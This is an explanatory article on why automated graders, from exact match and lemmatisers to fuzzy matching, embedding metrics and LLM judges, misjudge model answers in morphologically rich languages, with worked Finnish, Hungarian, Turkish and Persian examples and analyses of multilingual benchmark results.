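# Why automated graders may misjudge model answers in morphologically rich languages

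## Word forms, word order and the three kinds of grader

An automated grader is a procedure that gives a language model's answer a score or verdict without a person reading it. Benchmarks, the standard test sets developers use to compare models, depend on graders because a benchmark may hold thousands of questions and every new model has to answer all of them. Many of these benchmarks and graders were developed mainly around English. In *Square One Bias in NLP*, Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard (2022) found that almost 70% of the 461 papers presented as talks at ACL 2021, a leading conference on language technology, tested their methods only on English.

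Suppose a Finnish benchmark includes a question about where the country's parliament sits. The reference answer, which the benchmark counts as correct, is "Helsinki". A model replies "Helsingissä", which means "in Helsinki" and is what a Finn would naturally say. An exact-match grader marks this wrong because the two strings differ. It would also reject the English reply "in Helsinki", but in English this is easy to fix by searching for the reference anywhere inside the answer. That fix fails in Finnish because the k in "Helsinki" becomes a g before the ending, so "Helsingissä" doesn't contain the string "Helsinki".

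Hebrew has the same problem because it writes "in the house" as one word. Cohen, Merhav and colleagues (2025) point out in *HeQ*, a Hebrew reading-comprehension benchmark, that the answer "house" therefore scores zero for word overlap with the reference "in the house". In English the same answer scores 0.5, or two thirds after the usual clean-up removes "the" (the paper swaps these two figures).

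### How words change form

Inflection means changing a word's form to express grammar. English has a little of it, as in *house* and *houses* or *walk* and *walked*. The Finnish word *talossa* ("in the house") combines *talo* ("house") and *-ssa* ("in"). Each part is a morpheme, the smallest unit of a word that has a meaning or grammatical function. The lemma, or dictionary form, of *talossa* is *talo*.

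Case is inflection that shows how a noun relates to the rest of the sentence. Languages usually mark it with an ending or other attached piece, though the Surrey Morphology Group's *Grammatical Features Inventory* also counts changes of tone and changes inside the noun. Where English puts a separate word before an unchanged noun, Finnish changes the noun. Universal Dependencies, a project that annotates the grammar of many languages under one scheme, gives *talossa* for "in the house", *taloon* for "to the house" and *rahatta* for "without money". A Finnish noun can have many forms because case combines with number and with endings for "my" or "your". Nikolaev and Bermel searched 84 million words of online discussion for the 2,000 most frequent Finnish nouns. They found 104,783 different forms, or about 52 per noun, of which a reference list containing only the lemma covers one.

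Turkish builds long words by agglutination, joining separable pieces that each have one function. *Evlerinizden*, "from your houses", divides into *ev-ler-iniz-den*, or house-plural-your-from. The boundaries between pieces are clear, but the same piece can take different forms. Bickel and Nichols, in *Fusion of Selected Inflectional Formatives*, give the past-tense ending as *-ti* in *git-ti* ("went"), *-tı* in *yap-tı* ("did") and *-di* in *gel-di* ("came"). Its vowel and consonant depend on the verb before it. A program that cuts off endings has to handle all the variants.

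In fusion, the boundaries between the parts of a word are blurred, and one ending carries several functions at once. The *-ó* of Spanish *habló*, "he or she spoke", marks past tense, third person and singular together, and no part of it stands for the past alone. Hebrew and Arabic also change the inside of the word. Bickel and Nichols compare Hebrew *šamar-ti*, "I guarded", with *ʔe-šmor*, "I will guard". The personal marker moves from the end to the front, and the stem's vowels change too. Stripping the endings from these two words would leave two different strings.

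Textbooks arrange languages on a scale from Chinese, whose words mostly consist of a single morpheme, through Turkish and Latin to Arabic. Bickel and Nichols object that this scale mixes several properties that vary independently, such as how tightly a marker is attached to its word and how many meanings it carries. Studies of graders still use the scale's labels, such as "fusional". The labels are useful as long as nobody expects two languages with the same label, such as Spanish and Arabic, to cause identical problems.

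A non-Latin script does not imply rich morphology either. Persian uses a form of the Arabic script, but its nouns inflect far less than Finnish ones. "In Tehran" is *dar Tehrān*, a preposition followed by the unchanged name, so the fix that worked for "in Helsinki" also works there.

Endings also let word order vary. Russian *sobaka ukusila počtal'ona* (dog bit postman-OBJECT) means "the dog bit the postman", and so does *počtal'ona ukusila sobaka*, because the final *-a* of *počtal'ona* still marks the postman as the one bitten. Swapping the nouns in English reverses who bit whom. Linguists often call such word order "free", but Dryer, in *Order of Subject, Object and Verb*, considers that term misleading and prefers "flexible", since emphasis and context usually govern the choice. Dryer classes Russian as a flexible language in which subject-verb-object is the dominant order. For a grader,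 this flexibility means that two correct sentences with identical words may share few sequences of words.

### What goes in and what comes out

String matching compares the model's answer with the reference answer as sequences of characters. It returns either a yes or no, as in exact match, or a fraction showing how many words or letter sequences the two share. Because the comparison ignores meaning, any knowledge of grammar must be applied beforehand, when the program cleans up the text. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (2026), a shared test of everyday cultural knowledge in many languages, grades its short answers by exact match, but first reduces words to lemmas or stems in highly inflected languages such as Arabic. The organisers deliberately rejected looser comparison because "croissant" and "bread" are close in meaning, yet one of them may be the wrong answer to a question about what people eat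 for breakfast.

An embedding metric also takes two texts, but a neural network first converts each into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the metric measures how close the two lists are. The network is trained to place texts with related meanings near each other. *Multilingual Entity Linking Using Dense Retrieval* (Farhan, 2024) illustrates the benefit with two pairs of words. "Floor" and "flower" differ by only a few letters but have unrelated meanings, whereas "UK" and "Britain" share no letters but often name the same country. Some embedding metrics are trained further on human ratings to predict what a rater would say. In either case the output is a number, and somebody must decide how high it has to be for an answer to pass. *OpenHuEval* (2025), a Hungarian benchmark, does this in the usual way on its open fill-in-the-blank questions, counting an answer as correct if its similarity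 to any of the listed references exceeds a preset threshold.

An LLM judge is a large language model that is given written instructions, the question, the answer and often a reference, and returns a verdict or a mark. It can grade answers for which no reference exists, so it is the common choice for safety tests, which check whether a model went along with a harmful request. In *Beyond N-Grams*, a study of how to grade summaries in eight languages, Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025) gave Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro instructions in the same format as those for their human raters. A judge that is proficient in Finnish should interpret "Helsingissä" correctly. But it has no fixed rule that someone could inspect to find out how proficient it is or whether it grades Finnish as strictly as English.

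### Two errors and two gaps

A false rejection is a correct answer marked wrong, as with "Helsingissä", and a false acceptance is a wrong answer marked correct. Reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. A grader that reduces every word to its lemma will accept "Helsingissä", but it will also accept "Helsingistä" ("from Helsinki") when the question asks where a train is going and the reference says "to Helsinki", because lemmatization removes the case ending that distinguishes the two. Similarly, a threshold low enough to accept every inflected form will also accept some wrong answers, such as "croissant" for "bread".

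A comparison between languages can still be valid when the grader makes errors, provided the error rate is the same in every language. Grader bias between languages, a difference in error rates for answers of equal quality, can make the comparison misleading. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly in English and the same 80 in Finnish, and the grader wrongly rejects 2 of the correct answers in English and 12 in Finnish but makes no other mistakes. The published scores will be 78 and 68. The model will appear ten points worse in Finnish, entirely because of the grading.

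That is a measurement gap, whereas in a quality gap the model knows less, or writes worse, in Finnish. A low Finnish score can reflect either or both, and we can't tell which from the score alone. A measurement gap may also raise the Finnish score and hide a real weakness. If the model gets only 70 of the Finnish questions right and the grader passes 10 of the 30 wrong answers, the Finnish score is 80, level with a correctly graded English score.

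### Checking a grader against people

To find out how often a grader errs, researchers have people who read the language mark a sample of the same answers, then compare their marks with the grader's. If the marks lie on a scale, researchers usually compare them using correlation, a number between −1 and 1. It is close to 1 when the grader and the people give high marks to the same answers, near 0 when their marks are unrelated, and negative when the grader tends to give higher marks to answers that people rate lower.

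Correlation measured within one language can't show whether a grader marks that whole language too low. If an otherwise accurate judge marks out of 100 but takes ten points off every Finnish answer and none off any English one, its scores still have a correlation of 1 with the correct scores in each language. Checking the correlation one language at a time would miss the error, even though every comparison the judge makes between Finnish and English answers is wrong by ten points.

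For verdicts of right and wrong, the simplest yardstick is the share of answers on which grader and human agree. That share flatters the grader when most answers are correct, because two markers who both say "correct" most of the time will often coincide by luck. Kappa corrects for this. It is the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by the most that could have been gained over chance:

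κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Take 100 answers with these verdicts:

| | Grader: correct | Grader: wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human: correct | 70 | 10 |
| Human: wrong | 10 | 10 |

The two agree on 80 answers. Each marks 80% of the answers correct, so they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of them by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, much lower than the raw agreement of 80%. A grader that passed every answer would also agree with the human on 80 answers, but its kappa would be 0.

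The table shows that the grader rejects 10 of 80 correct answers (12.5%) but accepts half of the wrong ones, which neither summary number reveals. Kappa also changes with the difficulty of the test. If 95 of the 100 answers were correct and the two error rates stayed the same, kappa would drop to about 0.20. A comparison of kappas between a language in which a model does well and one in which it does badly should therefore include both error rates.

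Human marks also contain errors. Mondshine and colleagues had three people rate each summary from 1 to 4 for coherence and for completeness, and measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can be used with several raters and graded scales. For coherence, alpha was 0.71 in Hebrew but only 0.32 in Arabic and Turkish. When people disagree this much, even an excellent grader's scores will correlate weakly with theirs, and a careless reader may blame the grader. Samples can also be too small. Mondshine and colleagues calculated that detecting a reliable correlation takes about 400 items per language, while two earlier multilingual studies had used 150 and 90.

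### Explanations other than morphology

If a grader agrees less well with people in an inflected language than in English, inflection is one candidate cause, but a result from Persian shows how easily other effects can be mistaken for it. Farhan studied a related task, matching names in news articles to entries in a knowledge base, and replaced exact matching with embeddings in nine languages. If the gains came from handling word endings better, they should have been largest in the most inflected languages. The share of names matched correctly at the first attempt rose by 5.0 percentage points in Turkish, 2.6 in Arabic and 3.0 in English, but the largest gain was 12.1 points, in lightly inflected Persian. Farhan suspected a fault in the character encoding, but standardising the text did not help, and the cause remained unknown. The Persian test set was also very small, at 535 names.

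Scarce training data is the most serious alternative to morphology as an explanation for the errors of embeddings and LLM judges, which learn a language badly from too little text. Mondshine and colleagues tried to separate the two effects by choosing, for each of four types of morphology, one language with plenty of training text and one with little. The separation was imperfect, since Arabic fell below their own cut-off but was still used as the well-supplied language of its pair, partly because they could find raters for it.

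Some grading errors come from the script rather than the morphology. Some implementations of ROUGE, a widely used word-overlap score, discard characters outside the Latin alphabet, and a score that counts words between spaces means little in Chinese or Japanese, which do not put spaces between words. Spelling variation causes similar problems on a smaller scale. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* removes accents in Spanish, French and Greek before comparing answers, so that a correct answer is not marked wrong for a missing accent. Ordinary lower-casing routines often mishandle the Turkish dotted capital İ, so "İstanbul" may fail to match "istanbul" even though neither has a suffix.

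Many non-English benchmarks are translations, and Ruder and colleagues warn that translated text keeps traces of the source language in its word order and word choice, which tends to make models look better than they are. Translation can make grading easier or harder. A Finnish test set with English word order is easier to grade because it lacks the flexible sentences that Finns write. But if the translator leaves the reference answer as "Helsinki" when the Finnish question calls for "Helsingissä", the grader may reject the correct form.

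## Matching short answers against a reference

String matching suits questions with short answers, such as a name, a number or a single noun. For example, the Hungarian question *Melyik országban van Salzburg?* ("In which country is Salzburg?") might have "Ausztria" (Austria) as its reference answer. A Hungarian speaker would probably reply "Ausztriában" ("in Austria"), repeating the ending *-ban* from the question's *országban* ("in country"). The grader has to accept both "Ausztriában" and plain "Ausztria" but reject "Ausztrália" (Australia).

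### Exact match, containment and token overlap

Exact match first cleans up both texts, usually by lower-casing them and removing punctuation, and in English also the articles. If *a* is the cleaned answer and *R* the list of cleaned references, then

EM(a, R) = 1 if a equals some r in R, otherwise 0

If a grader requires an exact match with the reference "Ausztria", the Hungarian answer "Ausztriában" ("in Austria") scores 0. The English answer "in Austria" also scores 0 against the reference "Austria", but an English benchmark can avoid this by asking for a one-word answer. A model that follows the instruction then writes "Austria" and scores 1. A model answering in Hungarian can follow the same instruction with "Ausztriában", which is one word, and still score 0.

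Containment is more lenient. It gives 1 if some reference occurs anywhere inside the answer:

C(a, R) = 1 if some r in R is a substring of a, otherwise 0

"It is in Austria" now passes, but the Hungarian answer "Ausztriában" ("in Austria") still fails. Hungarian lengthens a final *a* to *á* before the ending, so the answer doesn't contain the string "Ausztria". "Németországban" ("in Germany") passes because it contains the whole name "Németország". A model's score on a Hungarian geography test will therefore depend partly on how many of the countries have Hungarian names ending in *a*, like India (*Indiában*), and how many have names ending in a consonant, like Switzerland (*Svájcban*).

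Containment also accepts some wrong answers. If the reference is "Ausztria", the answer "Nem Ausztria, hanem Németország" ("not Austria but Germany") passes, as its translation would in English. A short reference may also appear inside an unrelated word, as "rice" does in "licorice" and "hal" (fish) does in the Hungarian "halva" (the sweet). English benchmarks can prevent this second problem by matching whole words only. In Hungarian, that rule would reject "halva", but it would also reject "Németországban" ("in Germany") when the reference is "Németország", so containment would lose the little tolerance for endings that it had.

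Token-level F1 gives partial credit. A token here is a word between spaces. Precision is the share of the answer's tokens that also occur in the reference, recall is the share of the reference's tokens that also occur in the answer, and F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Token F1 gives partial credit, which is meant to make it less harsh than exact match. Suppose the reference is "Vienna, Austria" and a model replies "in Vienna, Austria". Two of the reply's three tokens match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.8. In Hungarian, the reference would be "Bécs, Ausztria" and a natural reply would be "Bécsben, Ausztriában". No tokens match, so F1 is 0. The wrong answer "Graz, Ausztria" shares one of its two tokens with the reference and scores 0.5, which is higher than the correct reply's score.

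### When a wrong form is a wrong answer

In all these cases the model's grammar was correct and the grader was at fault. Models also make grammatical mistakes, and someone must then decide whether an ungrammatical answer counts as wrong. *Empowering Cross-lingual Behavioral Testing of NLP Models with Typological Features* (Hlavnova and Ruder, 2023) provides useful cases. It introduces M2C, a tool that fills sentence templates with words in the right grammatical forms, and uses it to generate small reasoning tests in 12 languages, with 2,000 examples for each template.

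In one Russian test, Elena eats one of three pears on a table, and the question is how many pears are left. The expected answer is "Две", the feminine form of "two", because the Russian word for pear is feminine. PaLM-L, a 540-billion-parameter Google model from 2022, answered "Два", the masculine form. In a Slovak test, Katarína changes jobs and becomes a cook. The question "Who is Katarína?" uses the instrumental case, so the answer should be "Kuchárkou", but the model answered "Kuchárka", the dictionary form. Both answers count as errors in M2C, even though the model subtracted correctly and identified Katarína's new job, and Russian and Slovak readers would still understand the answers.

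Other slips do change the meaning. Asked in Finnish where the computers were, PaLM-L answered "Tuolien alla" ("under the chairs"), but in the text they were "Tuolin alla" ("under the chair"). Asked in Russian what a man sometimes does, it answered "Идёт в университет", which describes a single trip to the university in progress. The correct answer was the habitual "Ходит в университет". Hlavnova and Ruder wrote that test to check whether models distinguish the two, so accepting both verbs would defeat its purpose. A Finnish case falls in between. Asked "Who has a new mug?", the model answered "Isoäidilleni" ("to my grandmother") instead of "Isoäidilläni" ("my grandmother has"). The ending is wrong for the question, but the reader still learns who has the mug.

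A grader can ignore the ending when a question asks who, which or how many, as long as the answer identifies the right person, thing or number. When the question asks where something is going or how often it happens, the ending may contain the information asked for. Many Hungarians pronounce *-ban* without its *n*, so a model that answers the Salzburg question with "Ausztriába" ("to Austria") has made a common slip but named the right country. If the question is where a train is heading, "Ausztriába" is correct and "Ausztriából" ("from Austria") is wrong, though they differ by only two letters.

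The choice of policy can shift scores a good deal. Hlavnova and Ruder counted what share of PaLM-L's errors were errors of form. Applying those shares to the model's scores gives the following picture, in which the last column forgives every such error:

| Test | Strict score (%) | Errors due to form (%) | Score if forgiven (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovak, negated question | 90.0 | 51.8 | 95.2 |
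| Slovak, subtraction | 77.2 | 30.0 | 84.0 |
| Finnish, subtraction | 87.9 | 12.4 | 89.4 |
| Russian, conditional comparison | 31.0 | 25.6 | 48.7 |

The last column is an upper limit, since some of the forgiven errors, like the plural chairs, changed the meaning. The model scored 93.6% on subtraction in English, so its Slovak score was 16.4 points lower under strict marking and at least 9.6 points lower under lenient marking. These numbers are old. PaLM 2, released a year later, answered all the Slovak negated questions correctly, but still scored only 44.2% on the Russian conditional test.

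Strict marking is legitimate if a benchmark is meant to measure grammar as well as reasoning, as M2C partly is. But the strict score is misleading as a measure of reasoning alone, because a model can hardly make the same mistakes in English. Giving each answer separate marks for content and form would avoid this confusion. It would also close a loophole in the pear question, where a model that writes the digit "2" never has to choose between the feminine and the masculine.

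### Lemmatisers and stemmers

One way to fix mismatches caused by endings is to remove the endings from both the answer and the reference before comparing them. A lemmatiser looks up or predicts a word's dictionary form, so it should turn "Ausztriában" into "Ausztria" and "Ausztráliában" into "Ausztrália". The grader can then accept the first and reject the second, which none of the three rules above could do. It would also accept "Два" for "Две" and "Kuchárka" for "Kuchárkou".

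A grader that compares lemmas would also accept "Tuolien alla" for "Tuolin alla", because both forms of "chair" have the lemma *tuoli*. Lemmatisation applies the lenient policy to every question, including those where the ending matters, so the grader would accept "Ausztriából" for "Ausztriába" even when the question is where the train is heading. It would still treat the two Russian verbs as different, since they have different lemmas. A benchmark designer who uses a lemmatiser has therefore decided which grammatical differences count, perhaps without noticing.

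Even a perfect lemmatiser leaves some correct answers unmatched, because it normally undoes inflection but not derivation, the forming of new words from existing ones. If the reference answer is "Ausztria" ("Austria"), "Salzburg egy ausztriai város" ("Salzburg is an Austrian city") is correct, but *ausztriai* is an adjective with its own dictionary entry, so its lemma isn't "Ausztria".

Lemmatisers also make mistakes, and short answers give them little context. Asked "What does a dentist pull out?", a Hungarian might reply "fogat", the object form of *fog* (tooth). But *fogat* is also the dictionary form of a different word, meaning a horse-drawn carriage. A good lemmatiser would choose "tooth" in a sentence about dentists, but given only the one-word answer, it may choose "carriage", and the answer then fails to match "fog". Graders that lemmatise the answer alone leave out the question,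 which often contains the context needed to identify the right word.

Arabic makes this harder because its ordinary spelling leaves out most short vowels, so one written word can have several readings. *Lemmatization as a Classification Task* (Saeed and Habash, 2025) distinguishes words that look alike by choosing a combined label for each word: its lemma, part of speech and a short gloss of its meaning. The paper also reports that existing Arabic tools follow inconsistent standards and cover few kinds of text. An odd choice of dictionary form does no harm if the same program processes both the answer and the reference and repeats that choice, but it will cause false rejections if people wrote the reference lemmas by another convention. A tool trained on newspapers may also not recognise the name of a street snack.

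A stemmer is cruder, cutting off endings by rule whether or not what remains is a word. One that only removes *-ban* from "Ausztriában" leaves "Ausztriá", which still doesn't match, so it needs another rule to shorten the vowel. Cutting too much merges unrelated words. The Porter stemmer for English, for example, reduces both "university" and "universe" to "univers". Irish words also change at the front, and removing endings can't undo that. The city of Cork is *Corcaigh*, but "in Cork" is *i gCorcaigh* and "from Cork" is *ó Chorcaigh*.

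Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) had to choose tools of this kind for the 13 languages in *BLEND*, which include Amharic, Hausa and Assamese. The benchmark asks about everyday life in 16 countries and regions, with questions such as what preschool children commonly eat as a snack. For each question, five people from the relevant place gave up to three answers each. Reviewers removed nonsensical answers and grouped variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep". A model's answer counts as correct if it matches any of the human answers after the program applies a lemmatiser, a stemmer or accent removal, depending on the language. The scoring excludes questions that three or more people couldn't answer.

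The models' average score ranged from 79.22% on questions about the United States, asked in English, to 12.18% on questions about Ethiopia, asked in Amharic. Amharic is heavily inflected and has fewer language tools than English, so some of the 67-point gap may well come from correct answers being rejected, but most of it probably reflects a real difference in performance. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* later tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on the same benchmark. The model scored 80.2% on the American questions but only 42.2% on the Ethiopian questions in English, where Amharic endings can't affect the grading. It scored 35.4% on the Ethiopian questions in Amharic.

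### Comparing letters instead of words

Another family of repairs does without grammar and measures how many letters two strings have in common. Character 3-gram recall splits the reference into overlapping sequences of three letters and counts how many of them also occur in the answer:

recall₃ = (3-grams of the reference found in the answer) / (3-grams of the reference)

"Ausztria" (Austria) contains six three-letter sequences: *aus, usz, szt, ztr, tri* and *ria*. "Ausztriában" (in Austria) contains all of them except *ria*, so it scores 5/6. Chirkova and colleagues devised the measure in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in Multilingual Settings* (2024) to handle names that writers transliterate in several ways, rather than inflection. It suits that purpose, since the spelling "Chaikovsky" contains eight of the nine sequences in "Tchaikovsky" but would fail exact match.

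Fuzzy matching scores the resemblance between two whole strings, typically from 0 to 100. One widely used formula takes the longest series of letters that occurs in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and compares its length *M* with the lengths of the two strings:

similarity = 100 × 2M / (length of answer + length of reference)

The benchmark ChiKhaPo (2025), which tests vocabulary knowledge in a very large number of languages, uses a fuzzy-match threshold of 75. The table shows both measures for the Austrian example and a few others.

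| Reference | Answer | Correct? | 3-gram recall | Fuzzy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ausztria | Ausztriában ("in Austria") | yes | 5/6 | 84 |
| Ausztria | Ausztrália ("Australia") | no | 4/6 | 89 |
| Prága | Prágában ("in Prague") | yes | 2/3 | 77 |
| eper | epret ("strawberry", as object) | yes | 0 | 67 |
| Helsinki | Helsingissä ("in Helsinki") | yes | 4/6 | 74 |

A 3-gram threshold between 4/6 and 5/6 would grade both Austrian answers correctly, but it would reject the Finnish "Helsingissä", which scores the same as the wrong "Ausztrália". Setting a separate threshold for each language doesn't solve the problem, because within Hungarian the correct "Prágában" also scores two thirds, and the correct "epret" scores zero because the stem loses a vowel in the middle. The problem is worst for short words, because they have few sequences and one changed letter can alter up to three of them.

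Fuzzy matching does worse here. With a threshold of 75, it accepts Australia and rejects "in Helsinki", and any threshold high enough to reject Australia would also reject every correct answer in the table. Another common formula divides the number of single-letter changes by the length of the longer string and subtracts the result from 1. Under this formula, "Ausztriában" scores 73 out of 100 and "Ausztrália" scores 80, so a threshold of 75 would reject the correct answer and accept the wrong one.

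The two country names also look alike in English. On the first formula, "Australia" scores 88 against "Austria", higher than "in Austria", which scores 82. But an English benchmark can accept "in Austria" without fuzzy matching by checking whether the answer contains "Austria" as a whole word, which also rules out "Australia". A benchmark in the inflected language needs fuzzy matching to accept ordinary inflected forms, so it risks confusing the two countries.

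Removing accents is simpler and does surprisingly well on Hungarian place names. It turns "Ausztriában" into "ausztriaban", which contains "ausztria", while the name for Australia still doesn't match. It also works for "Prágában", but not for "epret" or "Helsingissä", where other letters change. It also merges words that Hungarian spelling distinguishes, such as *kor* (age) and *kór* (disease).

### Listing the acceptable forms

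The grader can keep exact matching if the reference list includes every form that would be a good answer. For the Salzburg question, "Ausztria" and "Ausztriában" may be enough. Hungarian nouns, like Finnish ones, have many forms, but few of them answer any one question, so a native speaker can leave out the rest. For the train question, the list would contain "Ausztriába" and omit "Ausztriából". With lists, the grader can treat case endings differently from question to question, which it can't do with a lemmatiser.

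Hlavnova and Ruder graded this way. For each template, they worked out the possible outputs and wrote patterns and functions to recognise them. Producing the inflected forms took the most work. M2C can use UnimorphInflect, which generates inflected forms in 55 languages, but its accuracy on test data ranged from above 90% in many languages to 23% in Arabic. They recommended having people inspect the program's output, and for their own experiments they entered all the inflections by hand.

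If nobody checked the lists, 90% accuracy would leave out about one needed form in ten, and the grader would wrongly reject correct answers that used those forms. At 23%, most needed forms would be missing. The misspelled forms in their place would do less harm, because a model is unlikely to produce them, although one may occasionally match a real word. The same unchecked procedure would therefore be nearly adequate for one language and useless for another. The inflection program dates from 2019, and a current language model would probably do better, but a native speaker should still check its lists, particularly for languages with little written text.

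Lists also need synonyms and spelling variants, as well as inflected forms. For *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, annotators supplemented the answer "durén" (durian, a fruit) with "duren", without the accent, and "buah duren" ("durian fruit"). No list is complete, though, and a team that puts more work into the list for one language will make its grader more lenient in that language. A benchmark that compares languages should therefore report how many accepted forms it has per question in each language.

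### The human check on Persian answers

SemEval-2026 Task 7 combined several of these repairs and tested them on a large scale. Its organisers extended BLEND to 33 language-culture pairs, such as Basque in the Basque Country, Tamil in Sri Lanka and Arabic in Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia. More than 140 participants registered, and 62 teams submitted final entries. Systems could answer the short-answer questions in the local language or in English. For each new pair, five native speakers supplied the local answers. Reviewers merged minor variants such as "apple" and "apples" but kept "fruit" and "mango" apart because one is more specific. Answers were graded by exact match against these lists, after the same kind of clean-up as in BLEND.

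Iranmanesh, Frieder and Goharian, who competed as team GUIR, checked this grader by having human annotators mark their system's Persian answers. According to *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, the annotators gave the system a score 18 percentage points higher than lemma matching did. Because this difference equals false rejections minus false acceptances, the matcher must have wrongly rejected at least 18 of every 100 answers, and more if it also accepted some wrong ones.

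The organisers' account doesn't give the number of answers the team checked, so it's unclear how precise the figure is. If the team checked 100, and the annotators only overruled rejections, the true gap could be anywhere from about 10 to 26 points from sampling error alone. Even a 10-point gap would be serious for a leaderboard on which GUIR's average on the new datasets was less than one point behind the next team's.

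The account doesn't break the gap down by cause either. Both the team and the organisers describe Persian as morphologically rich and attribute the problem to the limits of lemma-based matching. Persian verbs inflect a lot, but most answers about food and festivals are nouns, which inflect only lightly. Other causes are plausible. Persian writers may attach the plural ending *-hā* to its noun or separate it with a space or a half-space, and a program may treat these as three different strings. Everyday speech has its own forms, such as *nun* for *nān* (bread), which a lemmatiser built for formal prose may not connect. A model may also name an ordinary breakfast that none of the five people mentioned but a human marker would accept, which would happen in any language. To separate these causes, someone would have to label the reason each answer was rejected.

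The 18 points also don't measure grader bias between languages, because there is no equivalent figure for English. People marking the English answers might also have found correct ones that the lists had missed. If their marking had raised the English score by 10 points, the bias against Persian would be 8 points, and if it had raised the score by 18, there would be no bias.

The organisers knew that exact matching was strict but judged it more reliable than a comparison by meaning, which might accept "croissant" for "bread". The example gives a good reason to worry about false acceptances, but it doesn't show which grader makes fewer errors overall. The organisers didn't report how many wrong answers a comparison by meaning would have accepted, and the Persian check suggests that exact matching rejected at least 18 correct answers in 100. They call short-answer grading an open problem and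 encourage work on measures that cope better with variation. Their objection is also weaker against repairs that work on word forms, because a list of inflected forms of "bread" would not include "croissant".

### Why native and English scores don't isolate the grader

Because SemEval-2026 Task 7 asked about the same cultures in the local language and in English, it is tempting to read the difference between the two scores as the harm done by matching. GPT-4.1, which the organisers ran as a baseline with simple instructions, got these scores:

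| Questions about | Local language (%) | English (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0 | 60.0 | −19.0 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2 | 43.4 | −12.2 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0 | 53.6 | −7.6 |
| Bulgaria (Bulgarian) | 60.2 | 57.0 | +3.2 |
| Egypt (Arabic) | 64.6 | 58.2 | +6.4 |
| Saudi Arabia (Arabic) | 61.4 | 54.4 | +7.0 |
| France (French) | 78.6 | 67.4 | +11.2 |

The results for Irish and Basque support the suspicion that inflection lowers scores, but those for Arabic don't. GPT-4.1 did better in Arabic than in English on Egypt and Saudi Arabia, but much worse on Morocco. The three varieties of Arabic have broadly similar morphology, so something else must account for most of the contrast. The scores are compatible with two explanations. GPT-4.1 may be less proficient in Moroccan Arabic, or the Moroccan annotators may have written their answers in dialect while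 the model replied in standard Arabic. In the second case, the grader would have rejected correct answers because their vocabulary differed from the reference.

English is also a poor baseline because its reference answers can miss valid spellings. The organisers produced them by translating the local answers with a tool and having a native speaker correct the result, with several versions where they thought it necessary. The name of an Egyptian dish has one usual spelling in Arabic but may have four or five in the Latin alphabet, and a model that uses an unlisted one gets no credit. A positive difference, such as Egypt's, may therefore reflect correct answers that were rejected in English. It may equally show that a question in Arabic brings out knowledge of Egypt that the same question in English doesn't.

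Comparing systems helps a little, because the same grader scored them all. GPT-4.1 scored 7.6 points lower in Basque than in English, while the winning team, king001, scored 4.8 points higher. A baseline model from Alibaba's Qwen family scored 24.2% in Irish and 51.6% in English, while the team K-NLPers scored 54.8% and 54.4%. A fixed penalty for answering in Irish or Basque can't produce such different gaps, so much of GPT-4.1's deficit must come from its answers. The grader may still account for some of the difference, because some teams limited answers to between one and three words or corrected their grammar afterwards, and may have gained points by using forms that the matcher happened to accept.

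Scores on the older BLEND questions, which the organisers had published in 2024, show how strongly exact matching rewards the right wording. Some teams scored 100% on them in Chinese and nearly 100% in Amharic and Algerian Arabic, and the organisers suspect that certain models had seen the data in training. In the original benchmark, an average of only 3.16 of the five annotators from the same country gave the most popular answer to a question. A model that had memorised the answer lists would outscore a well-informed native speaker who hadn't seen them, because it would reproduce the exact strings the grader accepts.

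Multiple-choice questions avoid string matching, since the model only has to pick a letter. GPT-4.1 scored 91.1% on the Irish set and 93.2% on the Basque set. However, the organisers posed these questions only in English, and choosing among four options is much easier than producing an answer. The high scores suggest that the model can recognise a good deal about life in Ireland and the Basque Country, but they can't show how many of its answers in Irish and Basque the matcher wrongly rejected.

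## Word-overlap scores for longer answers, and free word order

Exact match can't grade a summary or a translation, because two good ones almost never have identical wording. For longer texts, researchers count the words or letters that the answer shares with a reference text. The standard ways of counting, BLEU, ROUGE and chrF, date from 2002, 2004 and 2015. Developers still use them because they need very little computation and always give the same text the same score.

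### What the scores count

BLEU and ROUGE compare n-grams, which are runs of *n* neighbouring words. "Ali read the book" contains four 1-grams (its words) and three 2-grams: "Ali read", "read the" and "the book". ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, measures how much of the reference the answer covers:

ROUGE-N = (n-grams of the reference found in the answer) / (n-grams of the reference)

ROUGE-1 compares single words, and ROUGE-2 compares pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the number of words in the reference. Many programs combine these recall figures with precision into an F1 score, which equals recall when the two texts have the same length, as in the Turkish examples below.

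BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, in *BLEU* (2002), proposed for translations, measures precision instead. For each *n* from 1 to 4, it takes the share *pₙ* of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, and then multiplies:

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

*B* penalizes answers shorter than the reference. It equals e^(1 − r/c) for those answers, where *r* and *c* are the lengths of the reference and the answer, and 1 for all others. If any of the four shares is zero, the score is zero, so researchers usually compute BLEU over an entire test set rather than sentence by sentence.

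chrF applies the same idea to letters. By default, according to Language Weaver's *chrF (character n-gram F-score)*, a translation company's documentation page, it uses sequences of one to six characters. It averages precision *P* and recall *R* over the six lengths and combines them in a way that gives recall more weight:

chrF = 5 × P × R / (4 × P + R)

### The same words in another order

In Turkish, "Ali kitabı okudu" and "Kitabı Ali okudu" both mean "Ali read the book". In both, the ending of *kitabı* marks the book as the thing read. Suppose the first sentence is the model's answer and the second is the reference. Ignoring capitals, all three words match, so ROUGE-1 is 1. The answer's word pairs are "ali kitabı" and "kitabı okudu", while the reference's are "kitabı ali" and "ali okudu". No pairs match, so ROUGE-2 and BLEU are both 0. The longest sequence of words in the same order in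 both sentences has two words, so ROUGE-L is 0.67. chrF, which ignores spaces, is 0.56.

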